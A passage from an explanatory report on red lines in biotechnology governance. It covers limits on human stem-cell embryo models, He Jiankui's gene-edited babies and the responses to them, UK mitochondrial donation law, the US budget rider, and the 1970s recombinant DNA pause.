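Britain has so far not changed its statute and has relied on the voluntary Code. Cambridge Reproduction considered setting one limit for all models and decided against it, calling this a possible "holding position" until scientists know more. Instead, an oversight committee would set a limit for each project, no longer than the work requires, and researchers would have to say in advance how they will end the experiment. The Code forbids putting a human embryo model into the womb of a woman or an animal, or growing one to viability outside the body. If scientists concluded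 that a model could very probably develop fully in a womb, it would count as an embryo and come under the Act.

The Code has no legal force and depends on funders and journals refusing to support scientists who ignore it. Projects already under way do not need approval.

The ISSCR went through two other definitions before reaching a similar position. In 2016 it applied the 14-day limit to structures that might be able to become a whole organism. In 2021 it divided models into "integrated" models, which contained both the cells that form the body and the embryo's supporting tissues, and "non-integrated" models, which did not contain both. It required full review only for integrated models, partly because a model with placental cells might one day be able to implant.

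This was a reasonable guess, and Hanna's failed clumps seem to support it, since his models needed trophoblast to organise themselves. But Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025) found in *Stem cell-based embryo models*, an ISSCR working group report, that not every model seemed to need trophoblast to develop in an organised way. A scientist could therefore have built an advanced model without placental cells and avoided full review.

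ISSCR (2025) dropped the distinction that August. Every three-dimensional human model now needs a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. The society kept its ban on transferring models to a uterus and also banned growing them to the point of potential viability outside the body. Flat colonies like Warmflash's no longer need specialised review, although they can form a primitive streak, the landmark at which an experiment on an embryo must end.

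Researchers can still bypass the new rules, deliberately or not. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, note that committees usually review one protocol at a time. A laboratory could develop placental tissue in one project and an artificial womb lining in another, neither of which needs specialised review, and later combine them with an embryo model. Lewis and Holm want scientists to consult the committee as soon as they plan such a combination. They also criticise the guidelines for not explaining which ethical principle justifies limiting the time in culture, which leaves committees little basis for judging requests to extend it.

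PET's *Complexity without ethics* objects to the whole approach in the guidelines, which tell committees to look harder at more complex models. It argues that complexity matters only if it makes some morally important feature more likely, and that a committee asking about those features is in effect asking whether the model is integrated. The article also calls for shared standards, so that committees don't have to settle everything case by case.

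### Limits based on features

Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models*, try to supply such standards. They ask committees to consider five things:

- how far the model has developed
- how many organ systems it combines, and whether they work together
- whether it could reach the fetal stage, given both its own tissues and the equipment supporting it
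- whether it could form working neural circuits
- whether it has features that trouble the public, such as a beating heart, hands or a face

Scientists would state which stretch of development they want to study, when they will stop and how they will recognise that point. They would use the simplest model that can answer their question, and stop well before it could become something that might feel pain. The review would also cover equipment, so a scientist who plans to supply a missing placenta artificially would face the same scrutiny as one whose model has its own.

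Moris and colleagues do not intend the five features as cut-offs. That is defensible, since even the least controversial feature, pain perception, has no agreed date. Many scientists put the earliest possible pain perception at 22 to 24 weeks, while others point to nerve connections that form at 12 to 18 weeks. People also disagree about which features matter. The British Code says that a heartbeat is not necessarily ethically significant, but PET's *Public perspectives on stem-cell-based human embryo models* reports that some members of the public value a model because it has a beating heart. Without cut-offs, though, two committees could ask the same questions about the same model and stop it at different points.

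*A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026), by a group that includes Zernicka-Goetz and Robin Lovell-Badge, proposes firm limits. Ordinary research would stop when the neural tube closes, or when the model has both limb buds and a set number of somites, the blocks of tissue that give rise to the vertebrae. An embryo reaches this stage at about day 28. With stricter oversight, scientists could continue to the equivalent of day 56, but no model could ever be allowed to become capable of sensation. The lower limit is harder to avoid because it has alternative signs. A model without a neural tube might still reach it by developing limb buds and somites, although one engineered to lack both a neural tube and limb buds would not.

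### Easy to check or hard to go round

| What the limit refers to | How an inspector would check it | How a scientist could go round it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Read the record of how the laboratory made it | Start from stem cells |
| Elapsed time | Subtract one date from another | Start at a later stage or speed up development |
| Potential to become a person | No ethical direct test exists | Leave out a tissue it would need to survive |
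| Particular features | Examine the structure itself | Leave out the listed features and develop others |

Rules based on origin and elapsed time are easy to check because they depend on what the scientist did, which a laboratory can record. They are easy to avoid for the same reason, since a scientist can use a different method to produce much the same thing. A limit on AI training compute has the same weakness if developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

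Features are closer to what people care about, so changing the method does not remove the concern. But identifying the cells in these models usually means preserving and staining them, which ends the experiment. An inspector could stain one model and infer the state of others in its batch, but in Hanna's batches the others might have been two days ahead. Inspectors also need real embryos for comparison, and the 14-day limit prevents scientists from growing those to later stages. Oldak and colleagues' reference data included only one embryo past day 14, a specimen of 16 to 19 days. Extending the limit for embryos would therefore make a feature-based limit for models easier to enforce.

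Regulators can use each kind of limit for what it does well. They can decide who needs permission based on the starting material, since a laboratory knows whether it is building three-dimensional structures from human pluripotent cells. A committee can then set a time limit for each project based on how fast its model develops. As a ceiling, regulators can list features that no committee may allow a model to develop. The ISSCR's rules have the first two parts but no common ceiling on development short of viability.

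The ban on transfer to a uterus avoids most of these problems because it forbids an act, so an inspector does not have to decide what the model is, and a scientist cannot escape the ban by building the model differently. The ban on growing models to viability outside the body is less clear, since it depends on what a culture system is designed to do, and time-limited studies of implantation use some of the same equipment. In Britain, both bans exist only in guidance. Parliament could make it a crime to place any embryo model in a woman without first deciding whether the model is an embryo.

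## He Jiankui's edited babies and the responses

As far as anyone knows, nobody has placed an embryo model in a woman, so the ban on doing so is untested. A similar ban, on starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, failed in 2018. That November, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited.

### The limit before 2018

He used CRISPR, a tool that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it. The cell repairs the cut, often losing or adding a few letters of DNA, which can disable the gene. Sometimes the tool cuts in the wrong place. It can also edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others, which produces a mosaic, an embryo whose cells differ in their DNA.

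Mosaics are hard to detect because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If one cell in ten is wrong and the wrong cells are spread evenly, a sample of five would contain none of them 59% of the time, and the embryo would look fine.

In 2015, a team led by Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University became the first to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that *Nature* and *Science* rejected the team's paper and that most Western scientists disapproved, although the stem cell biologist George Daley pointed out that Huang had kept to the 14-day limit. The same year, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on editing the human germline.

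Scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China then held a summit in Washington in December. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) gave the organisers' conclusions. It called clinical use of germline editing irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy, there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate, and regulators oversaw it. The organisers wanted to revisit the question regularly as science and opinion changed.

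The organisers' red line lacked several things it needed to work. They did not explain how anyone would recognise a consensus or who would declare one. They had no way to detect breaches and no power to punish them, so they depended on national governments for both.

A 2003 Chinese guideline for research on embryonic stem cells prohibited this use of edited embryos, but Zou and colleagues note that breaking it did not lead to a specific charge or sentence. Officials could usually do no more than criticise or warn people who broke such rules.

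In the United States, a budget rider effectively bans clinical studies with gene-edited embryos. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Congress has attached the rider, which is roughly 100 words long, to each year's spending bills for about the past decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any proposal for such a study, and nobody may run one without going through the FDA.

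### Whether the 2017 report loosened the limit

In February 2017, the US National Academies published a longer report, *Human Genome Editing* (2017). Their news release, *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017), said that trials of heritable editing "could be permitted in the future", but only for serious conditions and only for couples with no reasonable alternative. Scientists could edit only a gene convincingly shown to cause the disease or strongly predispose people to it, and could change it only to a version already common among healthy people. The report also required good laboratory evidence, strict oversight, and follow-up over several generations.

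Some readers thought this was a large change. *Committee Says Human Genome Editing Ethically Permissible* (2017) said that treating heritable editing as a possibility was "the clearest break from prior norms". *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a survey of position statements, found that few other groups were willing to go as far and that most groups expressly opposed heritable editing for the time being.

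He Jiankui cited the academies' report in support of his work, which is the best evidence for the view that changing the wording from "irresponsible unless" to "permissible if" did harm. The two phrases can describe the same rule, but someone looking for permission will find it more easily in the second.

The rule had also changed somewhat. The 2015 organisers had required a societal consensus before anyone began, whereas the 2017 committee asked for continuing reassessment with public participation, which a trial could satisfy while the public was still divided.

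Defenders of the report can answer that He Jiankui ignored most of its conditions, so those conditions are hardly to blame for what he did. The 2015 statement was also conditional, and Chinese rules forbade the experiment regardless of the American academies' position. This argument is mostly persuasive about what caused the experiment, since He also went to some trouble to avoid the people who could have refused him.

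The report's weakness was that it named no international body to decide whether a project met the conditions, which left He free to decide for himself.

### The experiment

CCR5 is the gene for a protein on the surface of immune cells, and most strains of HIV use that protein to enter the cells. A small share of people, mostly of northern European descent, inherit two copies of the gene that are missing the same 32 DNA letters, and they are highly resistant to those strains. He Jiankui wanted to give embryos a similar resistance.

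Provincial investigators and the court that later tried him found that from March 2017 he recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. The consent form called the work an AIDS vaccine project. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so He had other people take the men's blood tests. His offer of free IVF must have been hard to turn down for couples who could not legally get it in China.

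An ethics committee should have stopped the project. He Jiankui had an approval form that appeared to come from a private hospital in Shenzhen, but the hospital denied approving anything, and a court found that he had forged the ethics papers.

One couple dropped out and two conceived. One of those two had twins, known as Lulu and Nana, in the autumn of 2018, and the other had a girl the following year.

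According to He's own data, neither twin has the natural 32-letter deletion in CCR5. Both of Nana's copies of the gene have small new changes that probably disable it. One of Lulu's copies is missing 15 letters and the other is normal, so she can probably still catch HIV. The team knew this before it transferred her embryo. Scientists who later examined the data, including the gene-editing specialist Kiran Musunuru, saw signs that the embryos were mosaic, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edits. He Jiankui reported one possible edit in the wrong place, but he had tested only a few cells from each embryo. Nobody can tell from those what the rest were like.

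Even a perfect edit would have done the girls little good. Clinics can already wash the sperm of a father with HIV to avoid infecting his child, and He's team did this too. The edit was supposed to protect the girls from a virus they might be exposed to years later and could avoid in other ways. In Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025), Musunuru calls the affair "the biggest medical story of the century so far", but one question it raised was what medical need the editing had met.

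### Who knew, and what happened to He

Several American scientists had known about the plan. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician, said He Jiankui told him in February 2018 and that he argued strongly against it. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello, an adviser to one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email that spring and disapproved. Neither made it public. Stanford later concluded that its researchers had not taken part in the experiment. Ben Hurlbut, a scholar at Arizona State University, told NPR that people in China also knew and that some supported He (*His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again*, 2023).

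It was not obvious whom these people should have told, which makes it harder to blame them for keeping quiet. He Jiankui claimed to have ethics approval, scientists routinely keep each other's unpublished work confidential, and no international body existed to receive a complaint.

A journalist found the trial in a Chinese registry, and the story came out on 25 November 2018, two days before a second summit opened in Hong Kong. He Jiankui released videos about the twins and defended his work at the summit. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers called his claim "unexpected and deeply disturbing", though it cannot have been unexpected to Porteus, who was on the committee. They judged the procedure irresponsible even if the edits proved real, and criticised its medical justification, design, protection of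 participants and secrecy.

In December 2019, a Shenzhen court convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Prosecutors had to use a general article of the criminal law on unlicensed medical activity because the 2003 guideline created no offence of its own.

### A pause or a path

The Hong Kong organisers still thought trials were too risky. But they wrote that it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards such trials, meaning the steps that take a treatment from the laboratory to patients. They wanted standards for laboratory evidence, checks on the competence of the people running trials, and enforceable rules of professional conduct. Their reasons were that the science had advanced in three years and that some parents who carried disease-causing mutations might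 benefit.

Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. In March 2019, scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, published a call in *Nature* for a moratorium. *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system* summarises its terms. Governments would voluntarily pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, and the group suggested five years. After that, each country could decide for itself whether to allow a particular use, but only after it had given public notice, consulted other countries, evaluated the case openly and established a broad consensus among its people. The moratorium would not cover laboratory research or treatments for existing patients.

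The case for a moratorium rested on the failure of earlier efforts. MIT Technology Review wrote of the 2015 statement, "a fat lot of good that did". A government that has made a public pledge can pass laws and send inspectors, while a summit committee can only express disapproval. Getz and Dellaire (2019), in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, supported the pause because it would give time to get the decision right.

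Some prominent scientists wouldn't sign the call for a moratorium. Stammzellen.NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019) reports that Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, preferred to support the academies' work on international standards. The 2015 organisers had split. Eric Lander and Françoise Baylis called for a moratorium, while Doudna, Daley and the chair, David Baltimore, had signed the 2018 call for a pathway.

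Despite their argument, both camps opposed any clinical use for now and accepted that some uses might be allowed eventually. According to Yeager's *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing*, the US academies of science and medicine, the Royal Society and the US National Institutes of Health all supported prohibiting such editing until there was an international framework.

The pathway and moratorium proposals differed in what they would settle first. A pathway gives honest researchers a standard to work towards and makes bad projects easier to expose. But people who write detailed instructions for doing something have usually stopped asking whether to do it, and publishing such a plan days after a breach could look like rewarding the breach. A moratorium leaves more room to decide against editing altogether, but the years may pass without anyone using them to decide, and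 the end date then becomes an argument for starting.

Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubted that a moratorium or conventional law would achieve its aims. They wanted people in the field to develop an "informed adaptive consensus", backed by existing indirect controls. Patents are one example. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the most precise editing tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using them to modify the human germline. However, nonprofit institutions and government agencies don't need a licence for internal research, and someone willing to forge an ethics approval might also infringe a patent.

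### What the commission and the WHO proposed

An international commission with members from ten countries worked out the pathway in the National Academies and the Royal Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020). It concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no chance of having a genetically related child without the disease.

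This group is small, because most couples at risk can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. If each parent carries one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, for instance, each embryo has a 75% chance of being unaffected. Editing is the only way for a couple to have an unaffected genetic child if every embryo will inherit the disease, as when both parents have two faulty copies.

Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen US births a year fall into this category. The commission thought there might be up to 200 such couples in India affected by the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa affected by sickle cell disease.

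Its members also found it "difficult to envision" how anyone could establish, before a pregnancy, that every cell of an embryo had the right edit. The pathway therefore began with a requirement that nobody knew how to meet. This gives people who wanted a moratorium much of what they wanted, for as long as the technical problem lasts.

The World Health Organization (WHO) focused on reducing secrecy in gene-editing research. The 18-member committee it set up in December 2018 published a governance framework in 2021 that offered principles and tools for governments with very different laws. The committee also recommended an international registry of gene-editing trials and a confidential channel for reporting illegal or unethical work. It did not rule on whether heritable editing should ever be allowed.

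A reporting channel is the measure best suited to what went wrong in 2018, since it would have given Mello and Porteus a place to report what they knew. Registration is less useful against someone like He, who entered his trial in a Chinese registry only after the twins' embryos had been implanted. Registration works if journals, funders and clinics refuse to deal with unregistered trials, and private investors may not care what those institutions do.

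### China writes an offence

China acted faster than the international bodies. Its 2020 Civil Code included a new article on research involving human genes and embryos, and that December a criminal law amendment created an offence of illegally editing or cloning embryos. Implanting an edited human embryo can now bring up to seven years in prison, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *In his own words* (2024).

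The government also widened ethical review in 2023, and in July 2024 a national ethics subcommittee issued guidelines on genome editing. The guidelines say that any clinical research on heritable editing is irresponsible and not allowed at present. It could be considered only once scientists had resolved safety and effectiveness and there was broad social consensus. This wording is very close to the 2015 summit's, but Zou and colleagues find the tone more supportive of innovation than in earlier Chinese policies.

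The criminal law closes the most obvious gap, because prosecutors no longer need to treat an edited pregnancy as a licensing matter, but it does less to fix institutions. Zou and colleagues describe several agencies with overlapping duties and none clearly in charge. They also quote a Chinese professor's complaint that members of hospital ethics committees often hold several posts and have no relevant training. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026), a report on deaths in trials unrelated to embryo editing, argues that regulation alone won't fix the conditions behind China's reputation as the "Wild East".

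### South Africa's disputed section

At the third summit, held in London in March 2023, the organisers again concluded that heritable editing had not been shown to be safe and effective and that the public debate about it was unfinished. The following year, South Africa seemed to depart from that position.

South Africa's national research ethics guidelines, issued in May 2024, contained a new section on heritable editing. It received little attention until October, when Baylis and Hasson (2024), in *South Africa amended its research guidelines*, wrote that the country appeared to be the first to explicitly permit the creation of genetically modified children. The council responsible denied this. Its chair conceded to the Daily Maverick (2024) that the wording might have caused confusion, but called the permissive reading "unconvincing" and said that neither the guidelines nor the National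 Health Act legalised heritable editing as therapy.

Section 57 of the Act bans reproductive cloning, and lawyers disagree about whether it also covers heritable editing. *In defence of South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council guidelines* (2025) responds to critics who argued that the guidelines allowed live births prematurely and that the law was uncertain. It is hard to see why the council needed guidelines for conducting heritable editing if the Act bans it, but if the Act doesn't, the guidelines were the main barrier to a researcher starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

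The council withdrew the section in 2025. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a national dialogue in Pretoria this October that reached no decision on whether to allow heritable editing. The law professor Donrich Thaldar argued there that constitutional protection of reproductive choice should extend to it, drawing on a recent court ruling about sex selection in IVF. He and his colleague Sheetal Soni still wanted a proper legislative process that did not assume the outcome.

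So a country came close to changing its position through a few paragraphs that the public had not discussed. Outsiders noticed the paragraphs five months late, and the country backed away once people read them.

### The companies

In May 2025, the leaders of three professional and industry bodies, including the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Undark reports that they estimated it would take "much more than a decade" to understand the risks. These bodies represent people who develop gene therapies for existing patients and who would suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public against gene editing in general. They have a commercial reason for caution, but their estimate may still be right.

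In August, NPR (2025) reported on Manhattan Project, later called Manhattan Genomics, the first company to announce publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. Its co-founder Cathy Tie said she wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency". Henry Greely told Stein (2025) that when companies move fast and break things in reproduction, "the things you are breaking are babies".

Undark names two other startups, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio. Preventive says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions, and Bootstrap Bio has made intelligence part of its pitch. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin was testing its technology in cells in New York by September.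 An opinion piece that Tie published in *Trends in Genetics* that month renewed intense scrutiny of heritable editing, according to an article listed by the Center for Genetics and Society.

Embryo editing methods have also improved. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) covered experiments with base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA without cutting both strands and so makes repair errors less likely. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) described the work from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University as exciting but called for a temporary moratorium. Better tools reduce unwanted edits, but a clinic still can't examine every cell of an embryo it intends to implant.

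Estimates of how long this will take vary suspiciously with who makes them. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 that with good funding "you could probably get this done" abroad in 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought the technology would be ready in three to five years.

He Jiankui is also trying to return. In 2024, he said he would experiment only on mice, monkeys and embryos that could not develop, and that he had turned down offers to continue his earlier work in countries with lax rules. By January 2026, he had changed his mind. Slashdot's *He Went To Prison for Gene-Editing Babies* summarises an interview in which he described a private laboratory in Beijing, $7 million from donors, and a plan to edit embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease. Because China bans the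 final step, he intended to hold human trials in South Africa. By then, the South African council had withdrawn its disputed section. In a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, he has also said that the Chinese government took his passport. He says all three girls are healthy and at primary school, but no outsider has been able to check this.

### Whether the norm survived

The limit has mostly held in practice. No one has announced another birth from an edited embryo since the third girl's. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov wanted to edit a gene for deafness, but he failed to get official approval and has not gone ahead without it. Even He Jiankui now speaks of going abroad because of Chinese law. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. Many countries had their bans before 2018, so that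 count can't show that the breach strengthened the norm, but the Chinese offence is a direct result of the breach.

What people are willing to say has changed more. The ISSCR's 2021 guidelines moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". In an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist reports hearing from scientists who privately think it is time to relax about editing embryos, though most are too timid to say so publicly. This suggests that the norm still has some force but could weaken quickly if a few respected people spoke up.

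The conditions that official bodies set for society's agreement do not show a steady slide.

| Year | Source of the condition | What should happen in society |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First summit's organisers | Broad consensus that the proposed use is appropriate |
| 2017 | US academies | Continuing reassessment with public participation |
| 2018 | Second summit's organisers | Attention to societal effects |
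| 2019 | Moratorium group | Broad consensus within the country concerned |
| 2024 | Chinese ethics subcommittee | Broad social consensus |

The requirement for consensus was weakest in the statement written during the week of He's announcement, but it had mostly been weakened before anyone knew about the twins. Later proposals brought it back. Consensus remains very hard to measure. Undark describes a 2020 Pew survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, while majorities in 16 of them considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and an investor in Preventive, has publicised Pew results showing approval of such treatment.

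The lack of reported cases since 2019 is limited evidence of the prohibition's strength, because most people had little to gain by crossing the line. Few couples need embryo editing to have a healthy child, the technique is still unreliable, and a doctor who tried it could go to prison. Embryologists similarly had little reason to cross the 14-day limit before 2016.

The companies change this, because a dozen eligible births a year in the United States can't support even one company. They will have to find customers in poorer countries, persuade regulators to accept couples who could use embryo testing instead, or sell enhancement. Berry drew this conclusion openly in Berkeley, where one of his slides read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". The academies' conditions rule out enhancement, so a company that won approval for the narrowest medical use would immediately have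 a financial reason to campaign against the remaining restrictions.

Before it closed, Manhattan Genomics was campaigning to revise the US rider. Hurlbut credits the rider with having "held a line" while people discuss whether the ban should be permanent. But the rider is fragile because, unlike Britain's 14-day limit, it ends if Congress leaves a paragraph out of next year's budget. The FDA would then have to judge applications on their merits, with no requirement to wait for a societal consensus.

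## Bans changed by a planned procedure

The US rider on embryo editing expires unless Congress renews it each year, but it doesn't specify what evidence would justify dropping it. Britain also bans clinics from using embryos with altered DNA to start a pregnancy, but Parliament gave ministers the power to make one exception, which they did in 2015.

### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have 37 genes, separate from the 20,000 or so in the nucleus. Children inherit these genes only from their mothers. Faults in them can cause blindness, heart failure and early death, and there is no cure. Embryo testing may find an embryo that inherited little of the faulty DNA if only some of a woman's mitochondrial DNA is faulty, but it is unlikely to help if nearly all of it is.

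Pronuclear transfer, a form of mitochondrial donation, offers these women another option. An embryologist fertilises one of the mother's eggs and one from a donor, removes the nuclear DNA from both, and puts the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor's egg. Almost all of the child's mitochondrial DNA then comes from the donor. A few of the mother's mitochondria come across with the nucleus, and one worry is that they will multiply.

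In 2008, Parliament amended the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act to bar clinics from placing in a woman any egg or embryo whose nuclear or mitochondrial DNA had been altered. The amendments also let ministers permit techniques that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, through regulations approved by both Houses. Parliament therefore decided who could relax the ban, and for what purpose, while scientists were still developing the techniques. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) describes most of the steps that followed.

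| When | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Newcastle University researchers | Asked the government for regulations |
| 2011, 2013 and 2014 | Expert panel convened by the HFEA | Reviewed safety and effectiveness |
| June 2012 | Nuffield Council on Bioethics | Published an ethical review |
| July to December 2012 | HFEA | Held workshops, focus groups and an open consultation |
| February to May 2014 | Department of Health | Consulted on draft regulations |
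| February 2015 | House of Commons and House of Lords | Approved the regulations |
| October 2015 | HFEA | Opened a licensing system |
| 2017 | HFEA | Licensed the Newcastle clinic |

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Novel techniques for the prevention of mitochondrial DNA disorders* (2012) supported the treatment on condition that researchers adequately proved it acceptably safe. The expert panel made the weaker finding that there was no evidence the treatment was unsafe, and in 2014 it still wanted more experiments before any clinic treated a patient.

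Parliament approved the treatment in principle before those experiments were finished, but no clinic could start until the regulator, the HFEA, decided the treatment was ready. The HFEA waited for a fourth review, in late 2016, before it accepted applications.

The public consultation on the draft regulations was less informative. Of the 1,857 responses, 1,541 did not answer the questions and only expressed support for or opposition to the treatment. Organised campaigns prompted many of these. Most of the other 316 agreed with the draft, though they were evenly split on whether children should be able to learn who the donor was. The regulations let children learn only information that does not identify the donor.

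MPs approved the mitochondrial donation regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords rejected an attempt to block them by 280 to 48, according to Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015). The exception covers two named techniques and one group of diseases. A clinic with an ordinary IVF licence needs separate approval, and the HFEA must also find a significant risk of serious disease in each patient's case.

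#### Whether this was germline modification

While preparing the regulations, the Department of Health adopted a working definition of genetic modification that covered only heritable changes to nuclear DNA, which excluded mitochondrial donation. Critics said the government had got past a ban by redefining what it prohibited. The fertility specialist Robert Winston, who supported the treatment, thought it plainly was genetic modification, because later generations would inherit the change. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her children.

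The government replied that mitochondrial genes only power the cell, and that a child's appearance and personality come from nuclear DNA. This is a reasonable ground for treating the two kinds of DNA differently, but the change is still heritable. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics had called the techniques germline therapy and supported them anyway, so ministers could have done the same.

They also did not need the new definition to change the law. The Act expressly bans altered mitochondrial DNA, and the regulations make an exception to that ban, so Parliament knew what it was permitting. The definition helped with presentation, but it also gave opponents a fair reason to distrust the next reassurance. Even with the new definition, editing nuclear DNA would still require a new Act.

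#### What happened to the children

Ten years after the vote, *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) reported the Newcastle clinic's results. Of 22 women whose eggs the clinic had injected with sperm in preparation for pronuclear transfer, seven had given birth to eight babies and one was still pregnant. A standard blood test found none of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of the babies. In the other three, the faulty DNA made up 5%, 12% and 16% of their mitochondrial DNA.

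These levels are probably too low to cause disease, since the risk of symptoms rises once levels pass about 60%. But the two highest are hard to explain. The team tested 62 embryos that were unsuitable for treatment and found levels no higher than 3.9%. It also found no sign in its records that the embryologists had carried over unusually large amounts of the mother's cell material in those two cases. The mother's mitochondria may have multiplied faster than the donor's, or ended up concentrated in the cells that formed the baby. British rules don't allow clinics to test these embryos before transfer, so the team can't tell when the increase happened. In a trial elsewhere of a related technique for infertility, one baby in six had between 40% and 60% of the mother's mitochondrial DNA.

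In a 2015 memorandum, the government told Parliament that both mitochondrial donation techniques "would be effective in preventing" transmission of serious disease. Hyslop and colleagues now call mitochondrial donation a "risk reduction strategy" until more is known. Without follow-up, families might still be told that it prevents transmission.

*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all eight babies were healthy at birth and have developed normally. One later had an abnormal heart rhythm and high blood fats, which responded to treatment, and another had a form of epilepsy that went away by itself. Eight children are too few to show whether the procedure contributed to either problem. Follow-up is voluntary, so the evidence depends on families continuing to take part.

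Few families have used the exception. The government had expected 10 to 20 a year at first, rising to about 80. By the time of the 2025 papers, the HFEA had approved 32 women, or about four a year. It had approved every application it had decided, but this is weak evidence of lax review, because the clinic had already directed many patients to embryo testing and others had withdrawn.

The public learned of the first births only in 2023, when *The Guardian* obtained a figure of "fewer than five" through a freedom of information request. The HFEA had to protect patients' privacy, but it could have published a short annual account of how the exception was working.

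### The American budget rider

The US rider covers mitochondrial donation as well as gene editing. Congress has attached it to spending bills since December 2015, according to Advisory Board (2019). In February 2016, a committee that the FDA had asked for advice concluded that trials of mitochondrial donation could be ethical under strict conditions. It recommended using only male embryos in the first trials, since men do not normally pass on their mitochondria. The rider prevented the FDA from acting on this advice.

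In 2019, a House subcommittee left the rider out of its spending bill. The full committee restored it about two weeks later with bipartisan support, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*. The rider appears again in the funding text for the 2027 budget year, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

This rider expires every year, which gives Congress a regular chance to review it, but it also prevents the American trials from which Congress would learn most. Congress could look at the British results, but nothing requires it to. The moratorium on heritable editing that scientists proposed in 2019 would at least have required a public evaluation before any country allowed a particular use.

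The rider has stopped the FDA from authorising a trial, as its supporters wanted, and opponents of the British exception may well prefer it. However, a patient who could benefit from mitochondrial donation cannot make a case to an expert body and must instead persuade Congress to change a spending bill.

### Recombinant DNA

American biologists had much less time to plan when they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which normally lives in the human gut. Some worried that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people.

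In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. Nobody could enforce the pause, but scientists appear to have observed it. They expected it to be short, and the group had proposed a meeting to decide what to do next.

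About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments were too dangerous to do yet.

The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one designed for the most dangerous organisms. Biological containment, which had three levels, meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. At the middle level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive. Copying random pieces of monkey DNA required much stronger containment than copying frog DNA, because a hidden monkey virus seemed more likely to infect people. The guidelines banned some work outright, including copying the genes for powerful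 toxins and deliberately releasing altered organisms.

#### How the rules were relaxed

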